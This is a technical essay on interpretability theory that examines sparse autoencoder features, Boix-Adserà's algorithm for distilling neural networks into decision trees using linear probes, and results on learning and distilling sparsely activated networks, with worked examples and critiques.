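The best evidence that sparse features are the network's own is the combination of two results: many latents return in nearly every one of 96 training runs, and removing these latents damages GPT-2's predictions. Chance would not make the same latents return so often, and removing them would not damage predictions if their descriptions only sounded plausible. Still, the runs share an objective that rewards sparse codes, so they could all distort the features in the same way, as they would with absorption.

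The method also determines much of the sparsity, since the researcher sets the number of active latents, either directly or through a penalty. One of the reference SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B averages 1,290 active latents per token out of 16,384. Raising the penalty by 25% lowers the average to 914, so neither number is a property of Gemma. We can at most test whether a particular latent survives when such settings change, and Leask and colleagues found in 2025 that many features change with the size of the dictionary.

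Martin-Linares and Ling tried to find latents that persist. They trained a Matryoshka SAE seven times in a row, each time keeping the latents that contributed most to the language model's predictions. The selections after the last two rounds had 197 latents in common. Because they copied the encoder directions of the selected latents into the next round and kept them fixed, this shows that the directions stay useful, but not that training would find them again by itself.

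Some latents are hardly sparse. Of the ten latents most strongly linked to sentiment in Enkhbayar's test, seven were active on more than half of the inputs. He had selected latents with high average activation, so the result is little evidence of how common such dense latents are, but it shows that discarding them as artefacts could remove useful information. A network might well represent some properties on every input, such as how formal a text is, and a method that assumes few features are present at a time is badly suited to those properties. Dense latents are not a problem for an extracted tree, which can test a number that is always nonzero as easily as one that is usually zero.

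Features that need more than one direction cause a different difficulty. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle in a plane. An SAE can describe any point on the circle with three latents 120° apart, using at most two at once. A second SAE could do so equally well with all three directions rotated by 60°, but the closest match between the old and new directions would have a cosine of only 0.5. None of the three latents would count as having reappeared by the criterion of Gerasimov and colleagues, although both SAEs had found the same plane. In their tests on artificial data with low-dimensional features, SAEs likewise recovered the region but not the individual directions. This may explain many of their unstable latents in GPT-2.

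In such a case there is no answer to which latents are real, because the network has only a plane and the axes come from the SAE. This matters less for extraction, because Boix-Adserà's theorems require certain quantities to be linear functions of the activations, and a linear function on a plane stays the same whichever axes describe it.

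## Extracting a decision tree from a network's internal representation

Boix-Adserà's algorithm for extracting decision trees can skip the search for features because linear functions of the activations are enough. He proved that the algorithm works for networks that meet its assumptions.

### Learning from examples and distilling a model

PAC-distillation adapts PAC-learning, a definition of learning that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". In PAC-learning, an unknown function f belongs to a known class F. The learner receives random inputs x₁, …, xₙ from an unknown distribution D, together with the labels f(x₁), …, f(xₙ), and must output a function g from a class G. Its error is the probability that g(x) ≠ f(x) on a new input from D. The learner succeeds if, for every distribution and every f in F,

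P(error(g) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the random sample. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, for example, g must be wrong on at most 1% of inputs in at least 95% of runs.

PAC-distillation has the same requirement, but the algorithm also receives f itself, so only the distribution remains unknown. If f is a neural network, the algorithm has all the weights, so it can run the network on any input and look at the activations. F is now called the source class and G the target class.

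Distillation is never harder than learning, because the algorithm can use f to label the inputs and then run any learner on them. It is trivial if F and G are the same class, since the algorithm can return f unchanged. It is impossible in some cases, such as when the source model always outputs 0 and the only target model always outputs 1. For such cases, Boix-Adserà defines an agnostic version, which only requires the error to be within ε of the lowest error achievable in the target class. His theorem about trees covers the non-agnostic version and assumes that the network computes a small tree exactly.

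When we distill in two steps, the total error is at most the sum of the errors from each step. If a network agrees with a smaller network on 99% of inputs, and the smaller network agrees with a tree on 98%, the tree agrees with the first network on at least 97%. Boix-Adserà suggests using such chains to compare the interpretability of model classes. If an efficient algorithm converts every model in a class F into one in a class G, then F is at least as interpretable as G, because anyone who prefers models in G can convert. By this standard, a network that meets his conditions is as interpretable as a tree, even if nobody can read the network before it is converted.

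### Juntas, where evaluating the network is enough

A junta, a function that depends on only k of its d inputs, is easier to learn than a tree. Researchers believe that learning a k-junta from noisy examples takes about dᵏ steps, roughly as many as trying every set of k inputs. For 100 input bits, there are 161,700 sets of three and about 75 million sets of five. The lower bound is proven only for statistical query algorithms, which use averages over the data instead of individual examples.

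Finding the relevant bits is much easier with a network that has already learned the junta, because we can choose the inputs. We start with two inputs that give different outputs, and make a third by copying the first and switching half of the bits where the two differ to the second's values. The third input's output must differ from that of at least one of the original two, so we keep those two inputs and repeat. With 100 bits, we need at most seven evaluations to reach two inputs that differ in only one bit but still give different outputs, which means the function depends on that bit.

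To find the next relevant bit, we fix the bits already found and vary the others at random until the output changes. Once we have all k bits, another 2ᵏ evaluations fill in the truth table.

Boix-Adserà cites a more refined procedure by Bshouty and Costa (2016), which needs on the order of k log d + 2ᵏ log(1/δ) evaluations. For three relevant bits out of 100 and δ = 0.01, that is about 60, ignoring constants. The rest of the computation takes time polynomial in d and 2ᵏ. The procedure needs no samples from D, and with probability 1 − δ the extracted junta agrees with the network on every input.

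This method uses only the network's outputs, so the architecture and the activations make no difference.

### Why trees are harder

A decision tree can test different variables on different branches, so a tree of depth 5 can depend on as many as 31 variables. Treating the tree as a junta is therefore impractical, because the truth table would have more than two billion rows.

Even if we know which variables matter, we don't know what order to test them in. Suppose a tree over 100 bits first tests x₃, then outputs x₇ if x₃ = 1 and x₅₂ if x₃ = 0. It contains three tests. Whatever the value of x₇, the output still depends on both x₃ and x₅₂, so the smallest equivalent tree that tests x₇ first has five tests, and the effects of bad early choices compound in deeper trees.

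Finding the smallest tree that fits a set of examples is NP-hard, so there is probably no polynomial-time algorithm for it. The fastest known method for learning trees from random examples is still Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's, published in 1989. If a tree with s nodes fits the data, their algorithm takes d^O(log s) steps, where d is the number of input bits. For 100 bits and a full tree of depth 5, which has 63 nodes, that is around 10¹² steps if we take the constant in the exponent to be 1. The tree it returns can also have far more than s nodes.

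Choosing the inputs helps much less than it does for juntas. Koch, Strassle and Tan proved in 2023 that the problem remains NP-hard even for an algorithm that can query the output on any input. Blanc, Lange, Qiao and Tan (2022) have a faster algorithm for the case where every string of input bits is equally likely. Its running time is about d² times a power of s/ε. The exponent grows slowly with s and 1/ε, so the algorithm isn't quite polynomial.

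An efficient algorithm for arbitrary input distributions therefore has to use more than the network's outputs, unless every NP problem can be solved efficiently. Boix-Adserà's algorithm uses the network's activations.

### What the network must represent

A literal is a variable or its negation, such as x₃ or ¬x₃. A conjunction is an AND of literals, which equals 1 if all of them are true and 0 otherwise. Each node of a decision tree corresponds to the conjunction of the answers that lead to it from the root. The small tree above has seven nodes, and so seven conjunctions:

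- the empty conjunction, for the root, which is always 1
- x₃ and ¬x₃
- x₃ ∧ x₇ and x₃ ∧ ¬x₇
- ¬x₃ ∧ x₅₂ and ¬x₃ ∧ ¬x₅₂

Let φ(x) be the vector of all the network's internal activations on input x. The theorem requires that for every path S from the root to a node, there is a coefficient vector w_S such that

‖w_S‖ ≤ τ and w_S · φ(x) = AND_S(x) for every input x.

This is the linear representation hypothesis with the path conjunctions as the chosen properties.

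Without the bound τ, very large coefficients could magnify tiny differences between activation vectors into almost any function. Doubling all the activations would halve the coefficients needed, so the restriction depends on the product τB, where B is the maximum length of φ(x).

If the condition holds for the leaves, it also holds for the inner nodes with a weaker bound. The conjunction for an inner node is the sum of the conjunctions for its two children, since exactly one of the two answers is true. We can therefore get an inner node's coefficient vector by adding the vectors of all the leaves below it, and its length is at most τ times the number of those leaves.

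A network can, however, produce the correct output without meeting the condition. The small tree outputs the sum of x₃ ∧ x₇ and ¬x₃ ∧ x₅₂, and a network could compute this sum without representing either term separately. The condition is therefore an assumption about how the network computes its output.

The condition has some theoretical support for juntas. Boix-Adserà cites his 2022 work with Abbe and Misiakiewicz on networks that learn a junta by gradient-based training. After this training, a linear function of the activations with moderate coefficients can compute any other junta on the same variables. Before training, some of these juntas would have needed coefficients that grow like a power of d. For trees, he tests the condition by experiment.

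A tree's intermediate steps are sparse. On any input, only the conjunctions along one path are true, which is 6 of the 63 in a full tree of depth 5. The algorithm requires only linearity and does not use this sparsity.

### First phase: growing the conjunctions

The search starts with the empty conjunction and adds one literal at a time. With 100 bits, there are 200 conjunctions of one literal, and each has 198 extensions to two literals.

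For each candidate, the algorithm fits a linear probe, which means that it looks for the vector w with ‖w‖ ≤ τ that minimizes the average squared error

E[(w · φ(x) − AND_S(x))²]

over uniformly random inputs. This is a convex optimization problem, so a standard method solves it in polynomial time. If the error is small, the algorithm keeps the conjunction and later extends it. Otherwise it drops the conjunction, along with any extensions that no other kept conjunction leads to.

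The error tolerance for a probe depends on the number of literals k. A conjunction of k literals is true on a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of uniform inputs, so a useless probe that always outputs 0 has a squared error of 2⁻ᵏ. Boix-Adserà sets the tolerance to an eighth of that error. For two literals, that probe has an error of 0.25 and the tolerance is about 0.03.

Under the linear representation condition, every conjunction in the tree has a probe with zero error, and so does every shorter conjunction on the way to it. The search therefore reaches all of them with high probability, but not with certainty, because it estimates the errors from samples. Other conjunctions may also pass. The second phase can leave them out, so they don't harm the result, but too many would slow the search.

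Without pruning, the number of conjunctions to test would be the sum of 2ⁱ × C(d, i) for i from 0 to the depth r, where C(d, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the d variables. For 100 bits and depth 2, this is 1 + 200 + 19,800 = 20,001. For depth 5, it is about 2.5 billion.

The probes use uniform inputs even if the tree is meant for some other distribution. The condition must therefore hold on arbitrary strings of bits, including many that never occur in practice. There is no particular reason to expect a network trained on realistic data to represent anything cleanly on such inputs.

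### Why few conjunctions can pass

The running time depends on a lemma that limits how many conjunctions one representation can support. If every conjunction in some set has k literals and a sufficiently accurate probe with ‖w‖ ≤ τ, the set contains at most

2^(3k+4) τ² B²

conjunctions. The number of input bits d does not appear in this bound. If τ²B² = 100, at most about 52 million conjunctions of five literals can pass, however long the input is. With 1,000 bits, there are about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ to choose from.

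Boix-Adserà proves the lemma by comparing determinants, but a shorter argument shows why it is true. If we write the bits as +1 and −1, then

x₁ ∧ x₂ = ¼(1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂).

The polynomial expansion of a conjunction of k literals includes the product of its k variables, with a coefficient of ±2⁻ᵏ. Products of different sets of variables are uncorrelated over uniform inputs, so each conjunction has a component that is missing from every conjunction of k literals on a different set of variables. The activations have to supply all of these components.

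Let χ_S be the product for the conjunction S, and let c_S = E[χ_S(x)φ(x)], the vector of its correlations with all the activations. If the probe is exact, then w_S · c_S = ±2⁻ᵏ, so c_S has a length of at least 2⁻ᵏ/τ. For a single activation, the squared correlations with all these products add up to at most the activation's mean square (this is Bessel's inequality). Adding over all the activations gives

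Σ_S ‖c_S‖² ≤ E‖φ(x)‖² ≤ B².

If there are N conjunctions, all on different sets of variables, the left side is at least N × 4⁻ᵏ/τ², so N ≤ 4ᵏτ²B². Each set of k variables allows 2ᵏ conjunctions, because each variable may be negated or not, so there are at most 2^(3k)τ²B² conjunctions in total. Boix-Adserà's additional factor of 16 allows for errors in the probes.

These errors must be small enough that a probe can't leave out the product, whose coefficient is only 2⁻ᵏ. The lemma as printed allows a squared error of 2^(−k−2), which is too large. The proof in the appendix needs a root-mean-square error of at most 2^(−k−2), or a squared error of at most 2^(−2k−4).

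A representation that contains only a constant 1 and the 100 input bits shows why the difference matters. The probe ¼(1 + x₁ + x₂) differs from x₁ ∧ x₂ by x₁x₂/4, so its squared error is 1/16, exactly what the printed lemma allows for k = 2. All 19,800 conjunctions of two literals have a probe with the same error. This exceeds the printed bound, which is 1,024 × 3/16 × 101 = 19,392, since τ² is 3/16 and ‖φ(x)‖² is 101. With more bits the bound fails by a wider margin, because the number of conjunctions grows with the square of d and the bound grows only in proportion to d.

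Giving the probes the stricter tolerance fixes this. The tree's own conjunctions still pass because their error is zero. The extra computation is polynomial in 2ᵏ, and the theorem's running times do not change.

### Second phase: assembling the best tree

The first phase produces a list of conjunctions, each of which could be a node of the tree. For each one, the algorithm estimates

v_S = E[AND_S(x)(2f(x) − 1)],

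where the average is now over the distribution D that the tree is meant for. The factor 2f(x) − 1 is +1 if the network outputs 1 and −1 if it outputs 0. So v_S is the share of all inputs that satisfy S and give the output 1, minus the share that satisfy S and give the output 0.

A leaf at S scores v_S if its label is 1 and −v_S if its label is 0. The leaf scores add up to the share of inputs on which the tree agrees with the network minus the share on which it disagrees, which equals twice the first share minus 1. The tree with the highest total score therefore agrees with the network most often.

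In the small example with uniform inputs, each of the four leaves covers a quarter of the inputs and is always right, so the total score is 1, which corresponds to 100% agreement. If the first phase had missed x₃ ∧ x₇, the tree would have to stop at x₃. The network outputs 1 on half of the inputs there and 0 on the other half, so that leaf would score 0. The total would fall to ½ and the agreement to 75%.

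The algorithm finds the best tree by dynamic programming. For every conjunction S on the list and every permitted size, it finds the best subtree that starts at S. This subtree either is a single leaf, with a score of |v_S|, or starts by testing some variable xⱼ. If it starts with a test, its score is the best score from S ∧ xⱼ plus the best score from S ∧ ¬xⱼ, with the permitted size divided between them. The algorithm begins with the longest conjunctions and works back to the root, so it can reuse the scores it has already computed.

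This doesn't contradict the NP-hardness results, because the list is short. The same procedure would find the best tree from a list of every conjunction with up to r literals, but would take about dʳ steps.

The samples from D don't need labels, since the network provides them. If each estimate of v_S is within ε/s of the true value, the errors over a whole tree add up to at most ε.

### Running times

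In Boix-Adserà's theorem, the running time for an arbitrary distribution is polynomial in the number of input bits d, the number of activations m, the tree size s, 1/ε, log(1/δ), τ, B and 2ʳ, where r is the depth of the tree. For the uniform distribution, it is polynomial in the same quantities except 2ʳ.

The exponential factor comes from the first phase. A conjunction of r literals is true on a 2⁻ʳ fraction of uniformly random inputs, so a probe needs at least about 2ʳ inputs to learn anything about it. The number of conjunctions that can pass also grows exponentially with their length.

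When D is uniform, the algorithm can ignore deep nodes because few inputs reach them. For example, a tree with 101 nodes might test 50 variables in a chain, where one answer to each test leads to a leaf and the other to the next test. Cutting every path at depth 14 causes errors on less than 1% of uniform inputs, because only one input in 16,384 reaches a node at that depth. Under another distribution, every input might reach the end of the chain, so the algorithm would need the full depth, and the factor of 2ʳ for depth r would be 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. The factor doesn't matter for a balanced tree, which already has about 2ʳ nodes. Boix-Adserà leaves open whether the exponential dependence on depth can be avoided.

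He describes his algorithm as the first to distill neural networks into decision trees in polynomial time, provided the linear representation condition holds. Nobody can check this condition in advance, because it refers to the tree the algorithm is supposed to find. Afterwards, the score from the second phase measures how well the extracted tree agrees with the network on the samples.

In his later paper on mixtures of experts, Boix-Adsera proposes distillation as a general way to study trained networks. One assumes that a network has a certain structure, distills it into a model with that structure, and checks whether the model reproduces the network's behaviour. If the extracted tree agrees with the network almost everywhere, the network computes a small tree. Failure is harder to interpret, because the network may not compute any small tree, or it may compute one whose steps are not linear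 functions of its activations.

### The experiment

Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on networks that had learned random decision trees over 100 bits. He generated five trees for each depth from 2 to 5 and trained a five-layer residual network on each. He trained on 100,000 labelled examples for the trees of depth 2 to 4, and 1,000,000 for those of depth 5.

He changed the first phase to make it practical. He trained each probe for 100 steps on 1,000 inputs. He then ranked the conjunctions at each level by their probes' errors on 10,000 other inputs and kept the best ones, instead of comparing each error with a fixed tolerance. He mainly varied the number kept per level. The table gives some of his results, and its last column compares the number of probes with that of an exhaustive search.

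| Depth | Kept per level | Agreement for the five trees | Average number of probes | Share of exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 2,141 | 10.7% |
| 2 | 200 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 20,001 | 100% |
| 3 | 10 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 0.87, 1.00 | 4,090 | 0.31% |
| 3 | 50 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 18,341 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 10 | 0.87, 0.81, 0.88, 0.74, 0.75 | 6,023 | 0.009% |
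| 4 | 100 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 0.94 | 52,943 | 0.08% |
| 4 | 200 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 93,519 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.81, 0.73, 0.69, 0.72, 0.75 | 7,930 | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 100 | 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.94, 0.87 | 71,525 | 0.003% |
| 5 | 500 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.97, 1.00, 0.97 | 289,190 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.97, 1.00, 1.00 | 539,362 | 0.02% |

With enough candidates, the algorithm recovered 19 of the 20 trees to within rounding. At depth 5 it needed 539,362 probes, about 0.02% of the 2.5 billion in an exhaustive search. The remaining tree had an agreement of 0.97, which is consistent with a single wrong leaf, since each leaf in a full tree of depth 5 covers 1/32 of uniform inputs, or about 3%.

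The second row is an exhaustive search, because there are only 200 literals and the algorithm keeps 200 per level. It therefore tests all 20,001 conjunctions. Keeping only ten candidates saves a modest amount at depth 2, and the evidence for pruning comes from the deeper trees.

A tree of depth 5 has at most 32 conjunctions at any level, yet keeping the 100 highest-ranked was not enough for any of the five trees. Keeping 1,000 brought the agreement to 1.00 for four of them, so the networks had learned these trees, but some of the trees' own conjunctions ranked below 100 others. This may be because the networks also represent many other conjunctions of the same variables, as the theory for juntas would suggest. The probes may also have been too noisy, since a conjunction of five literals is true on only about 31 of 1,000 random inputs.

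The number of candidates needed also grows quickly with depth. The smallest number Boix-Adserà tried that recovered all five trees was 10 at depth 2, 50 at depth 3 and 200 at depth 4. At depth 5, 1,000 was almost enough. The numbers tried were widely spaced, but if the number needed kept growing fivefold with each added level, a tree of depth 10 would need about three million candidates per level.

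Boix-Adserà describes the agreement figures as measuring how well the extracted tree approximates the true tree that the network computes. This is the same as fidelity, or agreement with the network, only if the network learned the true tree perfectly. That seems likely wherever the figure is 1.00, because the algorithm had access to the network but not to the true tree.

The experiment doesn't show whether networks trained on real data compute small trees, which is the most important open question. Every network learned from labels generated by a tree of depth 5 or less, so a small correct tree was known to exist. The inputs were also 100 separate bits, each of which the tree could test directly. Images and text don't come divided into such variables, so someone would first have to choose them.

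Boix-Adserà compares his algorithm with an exhaustive search but not with an ordinary tree learner trained on the network's outputs. On trees this shallow, such a learner might also do well if it had unlimited labels. The results support the claim that the networks represent the trees' steps linearly, but they don't show that a user would need the activations to recover such small trees.

### Earlier and later methods

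Researchers were extracting trees from networks long before this theorem. In 1994, Craven and Shavlik published a method for extracting rules from trained networks by sampling and queries, and in 1995 they published one for extracting trees. In 2017, Bastani, Kim and Bastani proposed extracting a simpler model as a general route to interpretability.

An extraction method that relies only on queries works with any kind of model because it assumes nothing about activations. But the hardness result of Koch, Strassle and Tan applies to it, so it can't be guaranteed to find a small tree efficiently in every case. It may still do well on particular networks, since hardness results are about the worst case.

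Older methods also need a lot of data before repeated extractions from one model consistently give the same result, according to papers by Hooker and colleagues from 2018 and 2022 that Boix-Adserà cites. His own algorithm could have the same problem even if its agreement were 1.00, because different trees can compute the same function, like the trees with three and five tests above.

*Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) also examines the network's internal structure. It treats each run of the network, from input to decision, as one path through an equivalent tree, and looks for the parts of the network that determine the path. A tree with a separate path for every input would just list the data, so such a method is useful only if many paths merge. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers a different kind of provable guarantee,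 certifying that circuits within vision networks agree with the full model over a continuous region of inputs.

The closest follow-up is by Le and Weber, who extend the tree algorithm to problems on graphs. Their result about paths of at most two edges shows that decision trees of polynomial size can't solve some of these problems, so they extract a graph neural network instead. Each vertex of the graph stores one bit. In every round, a small decision tree computes the vertex's new bit from those of its neighbours, and after l rounds the bit at one particular vertex is the output. This repeated updating is built into the graph neural network, so the algorithm only has to find the small tree.

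One could instead write out all l rounds as a single ordinary tree and apply Boix-Adserà's algorithm to that. If the small tree has depth r, Le and Weber estimate that the combined tree has depth up to about rˡ, which makes the running time exponential in rˡ. Their own algorithm takes time polynomial in sⁿ and 2^(nrl), where n is the number of vertices and s is the size of the small tree. They call it efficient only if n is fixed, l is constant and r is small, and they do not claim that it is practical for large graphs. For a graph of 10 vertices and a tree of 7 nodes, sⁿ is already about 280 million. If we ignore constants, their exponent nrl is smaller than rˡ only when nl is less than r^(l−1). With 10 vertices and two rounds, this requires a small tree of depth more than 20.

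Their linear representation condition is also harder to justify than the one for ordinary trees. It requires the network to represent the final output that the whole procedure would give if a single path conjunction replaced the small tree in every round. In an ordinary tree, the path conjunctions are steps of the computation that the network is supposed to have learned. The original procedure never computes this single-path output, so a network could solve the problem perfectly without computing it either.

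## What sparsity alone guarantees

Boix-Adserà's guarantee for decision trees depends on linear representation, not sparse activity. Awasthi and colleagues instead assume sparse activity and study what follows. Most of their results are about learning from examples rather than distillation.

### Networks with at most k active neurons

They study networks with n input bits, each +1 or −1, and one hidden layer of s ReLU neurons:

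h(x) = Σⱼ uⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · x − bⱼ)

The defining condition is that, on any input that can occur, at most k of the s neurons are active. W and B also limit the size of the weights and biases.

The limit of k active neurons must hold on every input, which is a strict requirement. About 90 of the 3,072 neurons in a T5-Base layer are active on an average token, but k would have to be the highest count on any token. For uniformly random inputs, Awasthi and colleagues can allow a very small share of inputs to exceed the limit.

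Sparsity limits the number of activation patterns, meaning the sets of neurons that can be active together. On all inputs that activate the same set, the network computes a single linear formula, the sum of uⱼ(wⱼ · x − bⱼ) over that set. With s = 1,000 neurons and at most k = 2 active at once, there are at most 500,501 patterns (one empty set, 1,000 single neurons and 499,500 pairs). Without the limit there could be up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. For a fixed k the count is polynomial in s, so in principle we could list every pattern with its formula.

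But the list is no simpler than the network. The formula for a pair is the sum of the formulas for its two neurons, so all 500,501 formulas follow from 1,000 of them. We would still have to evaluate the neurons to know which formula applies.

The structure is clearest when k = 1 and the network outputs only 0 and 1. An active neuron with a nonzero output weight then has to produce the 1 by itself, so the output is 1 exactly when such a neuron is active. Each neuron tests whether a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold, so the network is a list of s tests, at most one of which succeeds on any input. This follows from sparsity alone, but the list still has one test per neuron, and each test can involve all n inputs.

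### Sparse networks without a small tree

The parity of m bits is 1 if an even number of them are −1, and 0 otherwise. Awasthi and colleagues compute it with a network that never has more than one active neuron. Let T be the sum of the bits. Changing a bit from +1 to −1 lowers T by 2, so the parity is 1 exactly when T is one of m, m − 4, m − 8 and so on down to −m or just above it. The network has one neuron for each of these values a:

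parity = Σₐ 2 ReLU(½ − (T − a)²)

If T equals a, that neuron's activation is ½ and the output is 1. For every other neuron, T − a is at least 2 in size, so the ReLU returns zero. (The printed formula sums over all even a. If m is even, T is always even too, and that version outputs 1 on every input. Taking every fourth value corrects it.)

The square is a linear function of the bits and their pairwise products, but not of the bits alone. The network therefore receives the products as additional inputs, and it is sparse on all inputs whose products match their bits.

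For the parity of m = 20 bits, the paper's bound of 2m neurons gives 40, and the corrected sum needs only 11. A decision tree that tests the bits must test all 20 on every path, because changing an untested bit would change the parity. It therefore has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves.

Allowing the tree to be approximate hardly reduces its size. On uniform inputs, a leaf that leaves any bit untested is right for exactly half the inputs that reach it. A tree with 99% fidelity must therefore test all 20 bits for 98% of inputs, which still takes more than a million leaves. If the tree can also test the products y₁y₂, y₃y₄ and so on, it needs only 1,024 leaves.

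Parity is a simple function, however, since a chain of 19 two-input XOR gates computes it. The example shows only that a sparse network can have a small equivalent in one target class and require an enormous one in another.

Sparsity alone can't guarantee that a network has a much simpler equivalent, because some sparse networks have no short description in any class. Awasthi and colleagues show that a network with 2ᵖ neurons, at most one of them active, can compute any function of p bits, with one neuron for each row of the truth table. For p = 10, that is 1,024 neurons and 2¹⁰²⁴ different functions. Fewer than 2¹⁰²³ binary strings are shorter than 1,023 bits, so more than half of these functions need a description of at least 1,023 bits, whether as a tree, a circuit or anything else. Allowing ten wrong rows, for a fidelity of 99%, lowers that minimum by fewer than 80 bits.

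### Learning a sparse network from examples

Even with only one active neuron at a time, learning can be hard if the input distribution is arbitrary. Suppose examples are labelled with the parity of an unknown subset of m bits. A statistical query algorithm, which uses only averages over the data, needs a number of queries exponential in m to learn this parity, unless the averages are extremely precise. The sparse parity network has n = m² inputs, so the number of queries is exponential in √n.

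An algorithm that looks at individual examples can still find the subset by solving linear equations, so Awasthi and colleagues give a second argument, based on a cryptographic problem called learning with rounding. In this problem, the label depends on the inner product of a secret integer vector and a random one. That product has a limited number of possible values, so a network can compute the label with one neuron for each value, using the corresponding label as that neuron's output weight. Only one neuron is active at a time. An algorithm that could learn all such networks efficiently would also solve the cryptographic problem, which researchers believe is hard.

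Sparsity does help when all input bits are uniformly random. The proof uses average sensitivity, the average number of input bits that would change the output if flipped alone. The average sensitivity is 6 for the parity of six bits. It is only 2 for the two-bit index network, which also has six inputs, because the selected data bit always matters, each address bit matters half the time, and the other data bits never matter.

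Sparse activity keeps sensitivity low because rarely active neurons rarely switch. If a neuron is active on a share p of inputs, the average number of bits that switch it on or off is at most of order p√(n ln(1/p)). At most k neurons are active at once, so the shares of all s neurons add up to at most k. With 100 bits and 1,000 neurons that are each active on 0.1% of inputs, the bounds on these averages add up to about 26, ignoring constants. If each neuron were active on half the inputs, they would add up to about 4,200, which is too large to restrict a function of 100 bits. While the same neurons stay active, the output changes only linearly, and W and k limit the change.

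Low sensitivity means that a low-degree polynomial can approximate the network. Every function of ±1 bits is a sum of products of bits, each with a coefficient. Flipping a few random bits is likely to change the sign of a long product, so a function that is stable under such flips can't give long products much weight. The learner can therefore ignore products of more than d bits and fit the coefficients of the others by linear regression. This takes about nᵈ steps, with d of order

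(k⁸W⁴ log⁴(ns) + k⁶B⁴ log s) / ε²

where ε is the permitted squared error (halved, by the paper's convention).

For fixed k, W, B and ε, this is slower than polynomial time but much faster than exponential time. A learner probably can't do much better, because networks with one active neuron can compute every junta on log₂ s bits, and researchers believe that learning those takes about n^(log₂ s) steps. Without sparsity, a network with one hidden layer can compute the parity of many uniformly random bits, which rules out any comparable result for statistical query algorithms.

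The theorem describes how the degree bound grows, but the bound is uninformative at realistic sizes. With k, W and B all equal to 1, n = 100, s = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a degree of about 1.8 million if we ignore constants, although no function of 100 bits needs a degree above 100.

Sparsity also reduces the number of examples a learner needs, whatever their distribution. Awasthi and colleagues prove a bound of order ksn/ε², up to logarithms, whereas networks without the sparsity condition need at least order s²/ε². Sparsity helps because a neuron can fit noise only in the examples that activate it. Suppose 1,000 neurons share a million examples with random labels of ±1, and one neuron is active on each example. Each neuron then has about 1,000 examples, whose labels sum to about 32 in absolute value, so the total over all neurons is about 32,000. If every neuron were active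 on every example, each sum would be about 1,000 and the total about a million.

The factor n in the bound can cancel this advantage, since ksn is smaller than s² only if s is greater than kn. T5-Base has 768 inputs per block, so even with k = 90, kn is about 69,000, far more than the block's 3,072 neurons. Awasthi and colleagues suspected that the factor n was unnecessary, and *Nearly Tight Rademacher Bounds for Sparsely Activated Neural Networks* (2026) proves that it can be removed, up to logarithmic factors. Without n, the term is ks, which for these T5-Base values is about 34 times smaller than s².

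### What changes when the weights are given

PAC-distillation starts from a trained network, whose weights reveal what was hard to learn. In the parity network, only the bits in the secret subset have nonzero weights, so we can read the subset directly from the weights. The weights in the cryptographic example also contain its secret vector. Juntas, too, are hard to learn from examples but easy to extract from a network.

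Sparsity's reduction in the number of examples also matters less when extracting a simpler model, because few examples are needed anyway. Boix-Adserà proves that if every source model has arbitrarily good approximations in the target class, about log(1/δ)/ε sample inputs are enough to find one. The bound doesn't depend on the size of either class, as long as both are countable. Ignoring constants, about 300 inputs are enough for 99% fidelity in 95% of runs. Finding the target model may still take a very long time, and sparsity would be useful if it shortened the computation.

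Distillation is never harder than learning, so the theorem for uniform inputs is also a distillation theorem, with polynomials of degree d as its target class. It relies on sparsity alone, but the polynomials need not be simple. A polynomial of degree 3 in 100 bits can have 166,751 terms, and one of degree 5 can have 79 million.

Even a small polynomial can hide an obvious rule. Written as a polynomial, the two-bit index function is

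½ + ⅛ Σ d_α (1 + α₁a₁)(1 + α₂a₂),

where the sum runs over the four addresses α = (α₁, α₂) and d_α is the data bit at that address. Multiplied out, this has 17 terms. On any input, the 12 terms with unselected data bits cancel. The equivalent tree has seven tests, and anyone can follow it. With five address bits, the polynomial has 1,025 terms and the tree has 63 tests.

Small weights lead to a similar result. *ℓ1-regularized Neural Networks are Improperly Learnable in Polynomial Time* (Zhang, Lee and Jordan, 2015) gives an algorithm whose running time does not depend on the number of neurons if the weights are small enough. The algorithm returns a weighted sum with up to one term per training example. This sum predicts about as well as the best such network but is no easier to read.

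### The tree algorithm on the index network

The two-bit index network is as sparse as a useful network can be, and an equivalent tree exists. We can check with simple arithmetic whether Boix-Adserà's algorithm finds that tree. As printed, the algorithm must accept a clause (a conjunction of literals) with i literals if the best linear probe for it has a mean squared error of at most 2^(−i−3), and reject it if the error is at least 2^(−i−2). These limits are 1/16 and 1/8 for one literal, and 1/32 and 1/16 for two.

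Suppose the representation consists of a constant 1 and the four hidden activations, and take the clause "the first address bit is +1". On half of the 64 inputs, some neuron is active and reveals the address, so a probe can predict exactly whether the clause is true. On the other half, every activation is zero and the clause is true half the time, so the best prediction is ½, with a squared error of ¼. The mean squared error over all inputs is then 1/8, so the clause must fail the probe test.

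The other address bit gives the same error, and the data bits give a larger one, 27/128. The search therefore never goes beyond single literals. The best tree it can build tests one data bit and agrees with the network on 62.5% of inputs.

Now add the six input bits to the representation. Every single literal becomes exact, since "a₁ is +1" equals (1 + a₁)/2. For an address clause with two literals, such as "a₁ and a₂ are both +1", we need

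¼(1 + a₁ + a₂ + a₁a₂).

The representation does not contain the product a₁a₂, but adding the hidden activations with the right signs gives a₁a₂ whenever a neuron is active, and 0 otherwise. The probe is then exact on half the inputs and wrong by ¼ on the rest, so its mean squared error is 1/32. The algorithm must accept the clause. It then adds the data bits and finds the tree with seven tests, which agrees with the network on every input.

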